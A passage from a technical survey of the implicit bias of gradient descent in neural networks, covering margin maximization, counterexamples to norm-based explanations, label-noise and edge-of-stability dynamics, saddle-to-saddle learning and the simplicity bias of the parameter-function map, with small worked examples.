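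Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases once the training loss is low enough. For exponential loss, summed over the examples, "low enough" means below 1, which guarantees that every score is positive. The smoothed margin is

log(1/loss) / ‖θ‖^L,

and its difference from the true normalized margin goes to zero as the weights grow.

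The proof splits the motion of the weights into a part that lengthens the weight vector and a part that turns it. The smoothed margin rises whenever the vector turns, by an amount that depends on the square of the turning speed. Since the margin has an upper limit, the turning can't stay large forever. At moments when it is small, the direction nearly satisfies the first-order conditions for solving

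minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to y Φ(θ; x) ≥ 1 for every training example.

This is the problem of finding the widest normalized margin. Its first-order conditions, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, require θ to be a linear combination, with nonnegative coefficients, of the score gradients of the examples whose score is exactly 1. In the linear model, those gradients are the support vectors multiplied by their labels.

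Lyu and Li showed that any direction the weights keep returning to satisfies these conditions, but left open whether the direction converges. For some smooth homogeneous functions, the direction circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky proved that it converges for networks built from standard homogeneous layers, because it traces a path of finite length. According to *Flavors of Margin* (2024), the directions reached by other kinds of steepest descent, including coordinate descent and sign descent, satisfy the corresponding conditions for a margin measured in each method's own norm.

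Convergence is slow here too. The length of the weight vector grows like (log t)^(1/L), so for a three-layer network, going from a million steps to a trillion lengthens it by only about a quarter. When Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits with a constant step size, the normalized margin was about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 passes through the data. When they instead enlarged the steps as the loss fell, the margin reached about 1.2 × 10⁻³, but by then the loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, far lower than ordinary training reaches.

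A wide network can still leave the kernel regime if it trains for long enough. Ji and Telgarsky trained a two-layer network with 10,000 hidden units on synthetic data. Its decision boundary kept changing after the network had classified every example correctly, and did not end close to the widest-margin classifier that the kernel account predicts.

### When the stationary point is not the widest margin

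The KKT conditions are necessary for a maximum but not sufficient in a deep network. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, compare the result to a proof that an algorithm reaches a point with zero gradient, which could be a minimum, a saddle or something else.

In a two-layer diagonal network, a point can satisfy the KKT conditions without being even a local optimum. Suppose the predictor is u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂ and the single training input (2, 1) is labeled +1, so the constraint is 2u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ ≥ 1. Setting u₂ = v₂ = 1 and the other two weights to zero satisfies the KKT conditions, with a squared length of 2. Raising u₁ and v₁ to a small number ε and shrinking u₂ and v₂ just enough to keep the score at 1 reduces the squared length to 2 − 2ε², so the original point is not a local optimum. The best solution has u₁ = v₁ = √½ and the other weights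 at zero, with a squared length of 1.

Gradient flow reaches the bad point if u₁ and v₁ both start at exactly zero, because the gradient of each is proportional to the other, so both stay at zero. A random start almost never sets them to zero. Vardi and colleagues also proved that in two-layer linear networks without shared weights, a KKT point is a global optimum if every hidden unit has at least one nonzero weight. For fully connected linear networks of any depth, gradient flow always converges to a global optimum.

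ReLU networks offer fewer guarantees. Vardi and colleagues proved that on some data sets, a two-layer fully connected ReLU network started from random weights has a positive probability of converging to a KKT point that isn't a local optimum. In their example, the weights of one of the two hidden units don't change during training. Suppose the inputs are (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labeled +1, and one unit's weights start out pointing straight down. Its weighted sum is negative for both inputs, so its output and gradient are zero and its weights stay fixed. The other unit has to fit both examples alone. To give each a score of 1, it needs weights with a squared length of at least 8, whereas two active units, one for each input, could do it with a total of 3.9. With these inputs, a unit with a random starting direction has about an 8% chance of being inactive on both.

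If every hidden unit receives a nonzero input on every training example, a KKT point of a two-layer ReLU network without shared weights is a local optimum, though it may not be a global one. In networks with shared weights, such as convolutional networks, a KKT point that meets this condition may not even be a local optimum.

When training does reach the widest margin in weight space, the resulting predictor depends on the architecture. Vardi and colleagues summarize earlier results showing that, among linear networks with L layers, fully connected networks minimize the Euclidean norm of the predictor's coefficients wᵢ, while diagonal networks minimize Σ|wᵢ|^(2/L). Convolutional networks with full-size filters minimize the same sum for the coefficients' Fourier transform, which favours predictors made of few frequencies. All three can represent every linear predictor, but they can favour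 different ones on the same data. On the input (2, 1) with label +1, the two-layer fully connected network converges to the direction of (0.4, 0.2), while the widest-margin solution for the two-layer diagonal network is (½, 0). The first predictor classifies the new input (0, 1) as positive, and the second gives it a score of zero.

### A matrix whose norms all grow

Some other norm might cover the remaining cases. Researchers have tested this possibility mainly on matrix completion, the task of filling in a matrix's missing entries from the observed ones. The model is a linear network that outputs the whole matrix as a product of two or more weight matrices. When the starting weights are small, gradient descent tends to produce a matrix of low rank, meaning one with few nonzero singular values. An early conjecture was that gradient descent minimizes the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular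 values.

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020) gives a counterexample to this conjecture and to every similar one. The observed entries are two 1s off the diagonal and a 0 on it:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | a (unobserved) | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

The determinant of this matrix is a · 0 − 1 · 1 = −1 for every a, so its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ always multiply to 1. Their squares add up to the sum of the squared entries, a² + 2. It follows that

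σ₁ + σ₂ = √(a² + 4) and σ₁ − σ₂ = |a|.

The nuclear norm is therefore smallest at a = 0, where both singular values are 1. No completion has rank 1, but the matrix gets closer to rank 1 as a grows. At a = 10 the singular values are about 10.1 and 0.099, and at a = 100 they are about 100 and 0.01. So moving the matrix closer to rank 1 increases its nuclear norm.

Under gradient flow, which of the two happens depends on the sign of the starting determinant. Suppose the layers start balanced, which for two layers with product W₂W₁ means W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂. The determinant then changes at a rate equal to its current value times a bounded factor, so it can approach zero but never change sign. Every exact solution has determinant −1, so if the determinant starts positive, the loss can approach zero only if the unobserved entry a grows without limit in absolute value. Write b and c for the current off-diagonal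 entries and e for the entry that should be 0. A positive determinant requires ae > bc. If b, c and e are all within 0.01 of their targets, then |a| must be greater than 0.99²/0.01, or about 98. As the error shrinks to zero, this bound grows without limit, and so does every norm of the matrix.

A random start gives a positive determinant about half the time, and *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* proves that the norms diverge with probability at least 0.5, however small the starting weights. The proof also covers quasi-norms, such as (Σ|wᵢ|^(1/2))², which satisfy a weaker version of the triangle inequality.

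The example is deliberately extreme, since no exact solution has low rank. In matrix completion experiments by Woodworth and colleagues, where a low-rank solution did exist, gradient descent from small enough starting weights nearly minimized the nuclear norm and recovered the matrix. Both outcomes fit the proposal in *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) that gradient descent on these models is better understood as lowering rank than as minimizing a norm. Low rank and a small nuclear norm usually go together.

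### When no function of the weights will do

*How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* recounts Vardi and Shamir's 2021 proof that, even for a single ReLU unit trained on squared error, no explicit function of the weights, whether a norm or not, exactly describes which solution gradient flow selects. Their counterexample has three training examples with three coordinates each.

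A different example of the same size shows why. The unit outputs max(0, w·x), and the data are:

| Input | Target | Condition for an exact fit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | w₁ = 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0 |
| (0, −1, 1) | 3 | w₃ − w₂ = 3 |

Multiplying an example's input and target by 100 doesn't change which weights fit it, but it makes training fit that example about 10,000 times faster. Training starts from tiny weights that make the unit active on all three inputs.

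Suppose the first two examples are multiplied by 100. Training fits them first and reaches (1, −1, 0). Fitting the third example then moves the weights along (0, −1, 1), which makes the unit inactive on the second input, and training ends close to (1, −2, 1). If only the third example is multiplied by 100 instead, training first reaches (0, −1.5, 1.5). The unit is already inactive on the second input there, so the second example has almost no influence, and training ends close to (1, −1.5, 1.5).

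Both cases have the same exact solutions, but gradient flow selects different ones, which output 1 and 1.5 on the new input (0, 0, 1). If gradient flow were minimizing a function of the weights alone, that function would need its minimum over this one set to be at two different places. Rescaling the examples can't have this effect in a linear model, because the solution depends only on the starting weights, the span of the inputs and the set of solutions. A ReLU unit, however, can stop responding to an example partway through training, and the changes the example has already made to the weights remain.

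The result rules out an exact description but not approximate ones. Vardi and Shamir also proved that training moves a single ReLU unit's weights at most twice as far from their starting point as the nearest solution is. In the example above, the difference is much smaller, since the trained weight vector has length 2.45 and the shortest solution has length 2.35. The minimum-norm result holds exactly for a "leaky" ReLU, which responds weakly to negative signals, because no example ever stops contributing.

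Dauber and colleagues (2020) found a related limit without using neural networks. They constructed convex learning problems on which SGD predicts well on new data, and showed that no regularizer from a broad class, which includes all strongly convex functions, explains its success. A regularizer here is a function that training would implicitly minimize.

These are worst-case results. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* studies typical data instead, using models with one or two ReLU units and random inputs with very many coordinates. Two such inputs are nearly at right angles, so fitting one example hardly disturbs the others, and the set of examples on which each unit is active soon stops changing. Gradient descent then ends close to the minimum-norm solution but not exactly at it. If all coordinates have equal variance, the gap is proportional to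 √(n/d) for n examples with d coordinates. The proof covers ordinary gradient descent with small finite steps and any targets whose sizes are bounded above and away from zero.

The result relies on the strong assumption that the dimension d exceeds a large constant times n². For 10,000 examples, d must be well over 100 million. CIFAR-10 falls far short, with tens of thousands of photographs and 3,072 colour values in each.

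## Noise, step size and the order in which rules are learned

The example of the single ReLU unit showed that the solution can depend on which training example the network fits first. Much research therefore studies how the weights move during training instead of looking for a norm that the final solution minimizes. Some of this research covers the effects of finite, noisy steps, which gradient flow leaves out, and the rest covers the order in which a network learns different patterns.

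### The penalty hidden in a finite step

A step of gradient descent follows the slope at its starting point for its whole length, while gradient flow keeps turning as the slope changes. Write g for the gradient ∇L and H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which gives how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. In a time η, gradient flow takes the weights from w to

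w − ηg + (η²/2)Hg + …,

while one gradient step takes them to w − ηg. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, attribute the difference to a modified loss. Since Hg is half the gradient of ‖g‖², gradient descent on L stays close to gradient flow on

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

With this change, the error per step falls from order η² to order η³. The extra term penalizes regions where the loss is steep, so larger steps should lead training along shallower paths. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) derives the same expression as a first step towards analysing SGD. The penalty appears only when gradient descent is compared with gradient flow. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that comparing a full-batch step with −η∇L instead would give a difference of zero.

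In the linear running example, with input (2, 1) and target 1, the penalty selects nothing. Its gradient points along (2, 1), as the gradient of the loss does, so training still ends at (0.4, 0.2). That changes if each coefficient is a product of two weights, wᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. Then

‖∇L‖² = 2L · [4(u₁² + v₁²) + u₂² + v₂²],

and the bracket differs from one solution to another. But the factor L goes to zero as the network fits the example, and the penalty goes with it. Barrett and Dherin note that the modified loss has the same global minima as the original and doesn't help training escape from a local minimum. It can only bend the path on the way to a solution.

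In their two-weight model, larger steps led to solutions with a smaller Euclidean norm. In networks they trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, larger steps went with smaller gradients and higher test accuracy. When they added the penalty to the loss explicitly as a control, test accuracy rose. So the penalty can improve predictions, but the control doesn't show how much of the benefit of large steps comes from it.

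### Label noise and flat solutions

The eigenvalues of the Hessian are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. A solution is flat if these curvatures are all small, so that small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if some are large. The trace of the Hessian is the sum of the curvatures.

The noise in SGD disappears at an interpolating solution, because every example has zero gradient there and so every batch does too. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, observe that ordinary mini-batch SGD stays at any global minimum where it starts, even one that predicts poorly on new data. Training with label noise adds a fresh random amount, such as +δ or −δ, to the target at each step, so the weights keep moving.

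The running example with wᵢ = uᵢvᵢ shows why this leads to a drift and not just jitter. Let u₁ = v₁ = a and u₂ = v₂ = b, both positive, so the coefficients are a² and b². If e is the current error, including the noise, one step gives

a ← a(1 − 2ηe), b ← b(1 − ηe).

The ratio a/b² is therefore multiplied by

1 − (ηe/(1 − ηe))².

For small steps this factor is below 1 whether e is positive or negative. Without label noise, e soon goes to zero and the ratio stops changing. With label noise, the ratio keeps falling, while the ordinary gradient keeps 2a² + b² close to 1. So a goes to zero, b goes to 1, and the coefficients drift to (0, 1).

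The drift is slow compared with the fitting. With a step size of 0.01 and noise of ±1, drifting from (0.4, 0.2) to a point where w₂ is 0.99 takes about 37,000 steps. Near (0.4, 0.2), an error in fitting the example shrinks to 1% of its size in about 125 steps. Halving the step size quadruples the number of steps the drift takes but only doubles the number needed to shrink the error.

In general, the drift lowers the trace of the Hessian. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved that under label noise a solution with zero training error is stable only if it is a local minimum, among such solutions, of the average squared gradient of the network's output. For squared error this average equals the trace of the Hessian. In the example it is

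4(u₁² + v₁²) + u₂² + v₂².

For a given coefficient wᵢ, uᵢ² + vᵢ² is smallest when uᵢ and vᵢ have equal size, where it equals 2|wᵢ|. The smallest trace for a given predictor is therefore 2(4|w₁| + |w₂|). Among predictors with 2w₁ + w₂ = 1, this is smallest at w = (0, 1), which predicts 1 on the new input (0, 1). The first four rows below are the linear model's solutions, each with the smallest trace it could have when its coefficients are written as products.

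| Solution | Method that selects it | Smallest trace | Answer on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (½, 0) | Coordinate descent | 4 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.2) | Gradient descent | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| (⅓, ⅓) | Sign descent | 3.33 | ⅓ |
| (¼, ½) | Mirror descent, entropy potential | 3 | ½ |
| (0, 1) | Label-noise SGD on u and v | 2 | 1 |

Label noise has no such effect on the linear model itself. The gradient of its output is the input, so the trace is 5 at every solution.

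Blanc and colleagues could follow the drift only over a short distance. Damian and colleagues proved that label-noise SGD comes close to a stationary point of L + λR, where λ is the step size η times the noise variance divided by the batch size. For small steps, R is a quarter of the trace. For larger steps, R penalizes the largest curvatures more heavily. In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, Li, Wang and Arora (2021) described the whole path in the limit of small steps, over a number of steps proportional to 1/η². They applied this result to the diagonal networks of Woodworth and colleagues. With 100 examples and 1,000 coefficients, if gradient descent without noise starts in the kernel regime, its expected error is at least 90% of the error from predicting zero everywhere. Label-noise SGD leaves the kernel regime and recovers a sparse rule from as few examples as the minimum-ℓ1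 solution needs, up to a constant factor.

That success depends on all the inputs having a similar size. Label noise minimizes a weighted ℓ1 norm, in which each coefficient is weighted in proportion to the average square of its input. With inputs of ±1, the weights are equal and training finds the ordinary sparse solution. In the running example the weights are 4 and 1, so noise favours the coordinate with the smaller input. If the second coordinate is measured in decimetres, the weights become 4 and 100, training selects (½, 0), and the prediction for the same new input falls from 1 to 0.

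Blanc and colleagues also tested label noise on matrix recovery, using 2,500 measurements of a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 and starting SGD from the identity matrix. SGD fitted the measurements with or without label noise, but the error on new measurements went to zero only with noise. *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023) reports that label-noise SGD finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. So a norm can still describe the result in some models, even though training reaches it because of the noise.

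It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary training, since most training adds no noise to the labels. Blanc and colleagues note that label noise is equivalent to including each example twice, once with the target raised by δ and once with it lowered by δ, so that no predictor can fit the data exactly. No predictor can fit varied text exactly either, so language models may drift similarly, but these theorems don't prove it. The drift also depends on the kind of noise. Li and colleagues showed that noise of equal strength in every direction makes the weights move randomly along the set of solutions, with a drift that lowers the product of the nonzero curvatures instead of their sum.

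### Many hidden units, few directions

Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, study very wide two-layer ReLU networks trained with a penalty on the squared weights and with Gaussian noise, equally strong in every direction, added to each update. When the width goes to infinity and then the noise goes to zero, the hidden units' input weights and biases line up along at most 2P − 1 directions, provided the distribution of trained weights converges. Here P is the number of ways a flat cut can divide the training inputs into two groups, including leaving one group empty. Units that share a direction can be merged into one, so the network is effectively narrow. Liang and colleagues call this effective width collapse.

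For three inputs in a plane that don't lie on one line, P is 4, so at most seven directions remain, however many units the network has. For 1,000 inputs in general position in a plane, the bound is 999,001. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such a bound is too weak to guarantee good predictions on new data. The proof also needs the explicit penalty on the weights, so the result is about inductive bias and doesn't establish that SGD would have the same effect without the penalty.

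### Training at the edge of stability

Large steps can move training towards flatter solutions even without randomness. On a loss with constant curvature S, each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηS. If S is above 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the weights overshoot the minimum and land farther from it each time. Gradient descent therefore will not settle at a solution with curvature above 2/η unless it lands on it exactly.

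This alone rules out some solutions in the running example with wᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. Only one curvature is nonzero at a solution, so it equals the trace. At a step size of 0.6 the limit is 3.33, and neither (½, 0) nor (0.4, 0.2) can be stable, since their curvatures are at least 4 and 3.6. Every solution that predicts less than ⅓ on the new input is also too sharp to be stable. At a step size of 0.1 the limit is 20, and all the solutions in the table can be stable.

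Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian) during full-batch training. It rose to about 2/η, the stability limit for step size η, and then hovered there. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell in the long run. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness started rising again, towards the new limit of 300. On CIFAR-10, the sharpness of one convolutional network rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 under gradient flow, so ordinary gradient descent would need a step size under 0.0009 to stay below the limit. With log loss, the sharpness typically falls again near the end of training, because the loss curves very little once predictions are confident.

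*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) explains why training doesn't diverge. Suppose the weights swing a distance x to either side of a point, along the direction of greatest curvature. The average of the gradients at the two ends is the gradient at the middle plus (x²/2)∇S, where ∇S points towards higher sharpness. Training moves against the gradient, so the swings push the weights towards lower sharpness until the swings die down. Label noise works in much the same way. In the calculation with a and b, the ratio a/b² falls at every step with a nonzero error, so an error that alternates in sign lowers it just as a random one does.

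The central flow is a smooth path that includes this average push. In experiments on several kinds of network, it accurately predicted the long-run course of training, although its derivation is informal. Barrett and Dherin's modified loss did slightly better than gradient flow while training was stable but failed at the edge of stability, where most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow arises. So the penalty on squared gradients doesn't explain what large steps do in practice. For RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, the central flow also moves towards regions of lower curvature, where the optimizer can take larger steps. This work doesn't explain why sharpness rises. It covers only full-batch training, and extending it to SGD is an open problem.

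### Flatness depends on how the weights are scaled

Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that two networks can compute the same function but differ greatly in flatness. In the running example, u₂ = v₂ = 1 with the other weights at zero gives the predictor (0, 1) and a trace of 2. Changing to u₂ = 10 and v₂ = 0.1 leaves the predictor unchanged but raises the trace to about 100. Rescaling the weights on either side of a ReLU unit has the same effect. If the same predictor can be made as sharp as we like, its flatness can't explain how well it predicts.

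One reply is to compare predictors by the flattest weights that compute each of them, which is how the table above assigns a single trace to each solution. Label noise also moves training towards such weights. In the example, each step multiplies u₂² − v₂² by 1 − η²e², so the two weights become equal in size. The objection therefore doesn't refute the claim that training drifts towards low trace, because the theorem uses the same coordinates as training. The further claim that flat solutions predict better needs separate support. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues explicitly don't claim any link between sharpness and performance on new data.

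One can also define flatness so that rescaling has no effect, for instance by multiplying each weight's curvature by the square of that weight and adding the results. In the example, this sum is 8w₁² + 2w₂². Among the exact solutions, the sum is smallest at (¼, ½), which predicts ½ on the new input, while the solution with the smallest trace predicts 1. Both measures are unaffected by the rescaling, so that property isn't enough to identify the right notion of flatness.

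### Smooth patterns before jagged ones

Training can also favour a solution by learning it sooner. In 2019, Nasim Rahaman and colleagues found that ReLU networks have a frequency bias. When trained on a sum of waves, the networks learn the low-frequency waves first, even when the high-frequency ones have larger amplitudes.

The simplest explanation comes from the kernel regime, where the training error splits into patterns that each shrink exponentially at their own rate. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) summarizes earlier work showing that these rates determine which functions such a network is biased towards, and that common architectures are strongly biased towards simple ones.

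Suppose the training inputs are 0, ¼, ½ and ¾, with targets 1, 0, −1 and 0. The slow wave cos(2πx) fits them exactly, and so does the fast wave cos(10πx), which has five times the frequency. Let the predictor be p times the slow wave plus q times the fast one, and suppose each coefficient grows at a rate inversely proportional to the square of its wave's frequency. Both waves have the same values on the training inputs, so the same error drives both coefficients, but p grows 25 times as fast as q. Training ends with p at about 0.96 and q at about 0.04, because the slow wave removes almost all the error that could have made the fast one grow.

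This is again the minimum-norm solution, in coordinates where the slow wave has a larger input than the fast one. In the kernel regime, the bias toward what is learned quickly is therefore the same as the bias toward small norm. This equivalence fails when the features change during training.

### From saddle to saddle

A network that starts with small weights often learns in stages. The loss stays almost constant for a long time, drops quickly, and then levels off again. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) link these plateaus to saddles, points where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some directions.

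The best solution of a narrow network also exists inside any wider network of the same kind, as a point with zero gradient. One way to construct this point is to set the weights of the extra units to zero. If the narrow network can't fit the data, the point is usually a saddle of the wider network's loss. Paths also connect such points, and along them the wide network behaves like a narrower one, because two units with identical weights receive identical gradients and so stay identical. Training can follow such a path to one saddle, stay near it for a while, and leave along a path that uses one more unit.

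"Simple" here means that the architecture can express the function with few hidden units. This means low rank for a linear network, few kinks for a ReLU network, and few heads for an attention model. A simple function in this sense can still have high frequencies. For example, |x| takes only two ReLU units, but its corner contains arbitrarily high frequencies.

Take the loss

½(u₁v₁ − 2)² + ½(u₂v₂ − 1)²,

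with all four weights starting at 0.001. While the products are small, the first pair grows like e^(2t) and the second like e^t. Under gradient flow, u₁v₁ is halfway to its target at t = 3.6, when u₂v₂ is still only about 0.001. The loss levels off near 0.5, and the second product is halfway to its target only at t = 6.9. On the plateau the gradient for u₂ is proportional to v₂ and the reverse, so both stay small for a long time.

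In this example the stages are separate because one pattern in the data is stronger than the other. In attention models, differences in the starting weights can separate them instead. If each unit's weight grows at a rate equal to its own square, and two units start at 0.01 and 0.009, the second is only at 0.08 when the first reaches 1. Zhang and colleagues predicted that adding heads to simplified attention models would shorten the plateaus, because the best starting values would lie closer together. They also predicted that adding units to a linear network would have little effect. Their simulations confirmed both predictions.

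How an attention layer stores its weights also affects whether it learns patterns together or one at a time. According to *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), one simplified attention model has only two families of points with zero gradient, one before learning and one after, and its loss falls in a single drop. A second version has 2^d families, one for every subset of d patterns, and learns the patterns one after another, from strongest to weakest.

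Stages are common, but large random starting weights usually prevent them. Networks with tanh units, which respond almost linearly to small signals, start out the same way as linear networks but needn't pass near the next saddle. Zhang and colleagues' analysis of training dynamics covers only two-layer networks. For deeper ReLU networks, Bantzis et al. proved in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* that the fastest way out of the first saddle has nearly low-rank weights in the later layers, where the largest singular value of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other. They suggest that further saddles follow, but haven't proved it. It is unknown which layers of a large transformer would add units at each stage.

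### When an early rule stays

Whether a simple rule learned first will last depends mainly on the error it leaves. In the example with two products, the second pair of weights grew at a rate set by the remaining error. If the first rule fits every training example, that error is zero and nothing drives a second rule to grow. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme form of this, in which networks relied only on the simplest of several features, even though each one predicted the labels perfectly.

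If the simple rule fails on a few examples, training eventually corrects it, but this can take a long time when the exceptions are rare. Changing the second target from 1 to 0.01, as might happen if the pattern appeared in only 1% of the data, delays its halfway point from t = 6.9 to about t = 460. A run that stops at t = 100 would keep the simple rule even though a better fit exists.

A correction can also remove the early rule altogether. If the wave example has a fifth training input, at ⅛, with the target −0.707, the fast wave fits all five points and the slow wave doesn't. During training, the slow wave's coefficient rises to about 0.54 and then falls to zero, while the fast wave's coefficient rises to 1. The second stage is about 40 times slower than the first.

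Log loss never reaches zero, even when a rule classifies every example correctly. In the running example with products, let both pairs of weights start at α and the label be +1. Under gradient flow, the two coefficients then satisfy w₂ = α√w₁ throughout training. The second coefficient keeps growing, but the rule learned first accounts for an increasing share of the score.

Label noise can move training away from a rule that already fits perfectly. With squared error and all weights starting at 0.01, gradient descent in small steps first reaches a point near (½, 0), which predicts almost 0 on the new input. If each target then gets noise of ±1 and the step size is 0.01, the solution drifts along the line of exact fits. After about 70,000 more steps, the prediction is close to 1.

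## The view that the functions filling most of weight space win, and its tests

In the explanations so far, the optimizer determines the solution through the direction, size or noise of its steps, or through the order in which it fits the data. According to the volume hypothesis, the architecture is mainly responsible. On this view, most weight settings that fit the training data compute functions that also predict well, so almost any method of fitting the data would find a good predictor, and gradient descent's main advantage is speed.

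### Some functions are far commoner among random weights

An architecture maps weights to functions, and some functions can fill far more of weight space than others.

A single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, already has this property. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise. Draw w₁, w₂ and b independently from a normal distribution centred on zero. Of the 16 functions from two binary inputs to a binary output, the unit can compute 14, with these probabilities:

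| Functions | How many | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0; always 1 | 2 | 27.7% |
| Copy one input; invert one input | 4 | 4.8% |
| OR and its inverse | 2 | 4.2% |
| 1 only for (1, 0); 1 only for (0, 1); their inverses | 4 | 3.5% |
| AND and its inverse | 2 | 1.5% |
| "Exactly one input is 1" and its inverse | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the training examples are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), all labeled 0. Two functions fit, "always 0" and AND. They are equally likely if we count each function once, but "always 0" fills 19 times as much of weight space as AND. Gradient descent on log loss also picks "always 0", because the widest-margin solution outputs 0 on (1, 1). If the true function is AND, both methods get (1, 1) wrong.

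So filling a large volume of weight space helps a function generalize only if the function matches the real pattern in the data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) therefore treats the hypothesis as a consequence of a bias towards simple functions rather than as an explanation in its own right.

### A ceiling on the probability of complex functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, apply a general bound to neural networks:

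P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f. K(f) is an estimate of the description length of f, the number of bits in the shortest program that computes f. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on f. If a is 1, the upper bound on P(f) is 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times lower for a function of 60 bits than for a function of 20 bits.

The bound comes from a coding argument. If a short program can specify the architecture and the distribution of random weights, a slightly longer one can in principle compute P(f) for every function. A standard code then gives each function a codeword of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits, so a function with probability 1/1,024 gets about ten bits. That codeword and the program together describe f, so a function that comes up often has a short description.

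The reverse doesn't follow, since a simple function may be rare. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the argument doesn't prove that any map is biased. For example, if a model has 128 weights whose signs directly list its outputs on 128 possible inputs, all its functions have the same probability, 2⁻¹²⁸, and the bound still holds. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether real networks favour simple functions.

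Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. They drew up to ten billion random weight settings, counted how often each function came up, and ranked the functions by frequency. The function at rank r had a frequency close to 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. If this curve holds for all functions, their probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude, though ten billion draws can directly measure only about ten of those orders.

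The common functions were all simple by a Lempel–Ziv measure, which is based on how well a function's list of 128 outputs compresses. A function's probability also correlated with other measures of complexity, such as the size of its smallest Boolean expression. Trained networks of this kind predicted simple target functions much better than complex ones and failed on random ones.

### A bias strong enough to offset the number of complex functions

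Even if each simple function is more probable than each complex one, complex functions may be more probable in total because there are more of them. The number of functions with description length K grows roughly like 2^K. If P(f) falls like 2^(−K), the two effects cancel and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If P(f) falls only like 2^(−0.9K), the total grows like 2^(0.1K), so the 120-bit functions together are about 1,000 times as probable as the 20-bit functions together.

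Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested how much this matters, using the same 128 inputs and a ten-layer network of tanh units. Larger random weights weaken a tanh network's bias towards functions with low Lempel–Ziv complexity, whereas the scale of the weights barely affects which functions a ReLU network produces. The researchers trained networks on 64 of the inputs, starting from weights with a standard deviation of either 1 or 8, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half, and a uniformly random choice among them does no better than chance on the other half.

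Both kinds of network fitted the training half, but those that started with larger weights predicted simple targets much worse. SGD did not make up for their weaker bias towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that even in these networks, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function.

The starting weights also affect what gradient descent does, as the diagonal networks showed, so a change of scale could act through the optimizer as well as through the map from weights to functions. However, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the probability of each level of complexity among random networks by an estimate of how well functions at that level fit the data, and the product predicted the main trends in the complexity of the functions that training found at both scales.

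Not all neural networks have this bias. Damien Teney and colleagues reported in 2024 that it depends on components such as ReLU units, skip connections and layer normalization, and that other designs can favour functions of almost any complexity, as measured by their frequencies or compressibility. In 2025 they trained the activation function itself and found that activation functions favouring greater complexity outperformed ReLU on some tasks, including some with tabular data.

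### Volume at a small but nonzero loss

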